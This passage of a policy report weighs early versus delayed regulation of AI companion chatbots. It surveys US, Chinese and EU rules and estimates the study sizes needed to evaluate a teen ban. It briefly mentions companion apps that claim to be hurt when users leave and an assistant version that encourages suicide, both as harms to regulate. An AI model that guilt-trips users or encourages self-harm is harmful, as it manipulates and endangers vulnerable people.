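The report makes no policy recommendations. It describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

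### Acting early or waiting

Those who want early action fear a repeat of the delay seen with social media. Bengio and colleagues note that major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect, while AI systems improve from month to month. If a government waited for a five-year study before drafting a law, the law would not take effect for seven or eight years.

Others argue that hasty rules could take support away from people who benefit from it. Specialist mental health chatbots can produce small to moderate improvements in depression, according to research that Bengio and colleagues cite, and they are available at any hour. Rules can also intrude on people they don't protect. When Pennsylvania's House of Representatives passed a bill in September 2026 to protect children who use AI companions, a senior Republican criticised it as invasive (Williamsport Sun-Gazette, *House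 passes kids’ chatbot safety bill but gets pushback on invasiveness*, 2026). Age checks, for example, may require adults to prove who they are before they can talk privately.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because some mistaken rules would do much more harm than others. Suppose a companion app with 10 million users harms 2% of them and clearly helps 5%. Banning it would spare 200,000 people and take something valuable from 500,000. If the percentages were reversed, the ban would look much better, and nobody yet knows the real percentages. The case for stopping the app from claiming to be hurt when users leave doesn't depend on them, since hardly anyone benefits from such claims.

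Governments could therefore take a middle course, starting with cheap, reversible measures and building in evaluation. For example, a regulator could require large developers to stop their assistants from claiming to be hurt, first for a random half of accounts and three months later for the rest. An outside team would compare the two halves, and the rule would expire after two years unless lawmakers renewed it. Half the users would wait three months longer for protection, but the regulator would learn whether the rule worked.

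The middle course has weaknesses. A cheap measure can still do harm. For example, reminding users that a companion is not human might harm them. Lawmakers may also pass a weak measure and consider the problem solved. An expiry date helps with this only if someone has collected data on the measure's effects before it expires.

Some measures don't fit the approach. No regulator should leave half of an assistant's users with a version that encourages suicide in order to have a control group. Barring teenagers from AI companions is burdensome and hard to reverse for someone who loses one they relied on. The case for a ban has to rest on the view that the possible harm to children is serious enough to justify acting under uncertainty. That is a reasonable view, but the ban would still need evaluation.

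### What the law requires, and what evidence it will produce

Existing rules mostly tell companies how to behave, and few would show whether users are better off.

| Measure | Status | Main requirements | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC companion inquiry | Orders issued in September 2025 | Seven companies must describe their testing and monitoring | Whatever the companies have already measured |
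| New York's companion law | In force since November 2025 | A crisis protocol and regular AI notices | No reports on users' outcomes |
| California's SB 243 | In force since January 2026 | A crisis protocol, AI notices, and break reminders for minors | Yearly counts of crisis referrals, starting in July 2027 |
| New York's S 9051 | Lawmakers passed it in June 2026 | No companion chatbots for under-18s | A possible comparison with other states |
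| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft published in December 2025 | Providers must watch for dependence and step in | Safety assessments of large services |
| European Union's AI Act | Ban on harmful manipulation since February 2025 | No manipulation or exploitation that causes significant harm | Regulators need evidence of harm to enforce it |

California's law comes closest to requiring data on users. Companies will have to tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred someone to a crisis service in the previous year. The number will be hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that users are in more distress, that the software has become better at noticing distress, or that the company has more users. The count also won't show whether anyone contacted the service. It would be more informative to ask a random sample of the people who received a referral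 whether they sought help.

New York's newer bill, S 9051, would let the state's attorney general seek up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). If it takes effect, researchers could compare New York's teenagers with those in a state without a ban, and they would need far fewer participants if they surveyed only teenagers who already used companions before the ban. If a fifth of teenagers use companions, the ban stops half of them, and stopping improves their well-being by 0.2 SD, the average for all teenagers would rise by only 0.02 SD. Detecting that would take about 39,000 people in each state. Among the earlier users, the average would rise by 0.1 SD, which would take about 1,600 in each state to detect. Researchers would have to find those users before the ban began, because afterwards many would have a reason to hide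 their use.

China's draft would go further than the American laws. It would require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence on the service, intervene when they find signs of addiction, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a safety assessment. Monitoring dependence could produce a lot of data, but the study of donated ChatGPT histories suggests that inferring people's mental state from their chats is unreliable.

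The European Union's AI Act has no rules specific to AI companions, but it bans AI systems that manipulate people, or exploit vulnerabilities such as age or disability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Since August 2026 it has also required chatbot providers to make clear to users that they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. To use the ban against a companion app, a regulator would need to show how the app changes people's behaviour and what harm follows. Counting manipulative replies would not be enough, so trials and records of real use could matter a good deal in enforcement.

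The US Congress has moved more slowly than the states, which by June 2026 were filling the gap with their own protections for minors (PYMNTS, *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors*, 2026). That month the House passed a youth online safety package 267 to 117. The package left out a provision senators call essential, a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm) (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). A competing Senate measure made the package's future uncertain (Roll Call, *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage*, 2026). A Senate committee then advanced four proposals on addictive design and AI chatbots (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*).

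Another Senate bill, the SAFE KIDS Act, deals directly with children who rely on chatbots for emotional support. Republican John Curtis introduced it in June with Democrat Adam Schiff. Curtis wants parents to be confident that AI tools aren't "fostering unhealthy emotional dependence" (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026).

A duty of care could also encourage research. Under current incentives, a company may be safer not knowing whether its assistant makes children dependent. If the law required reasonable steps to prevent that harm, a company that had never tried to measure it would struggle to defend itself. Any of these federal bills not enacted before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.
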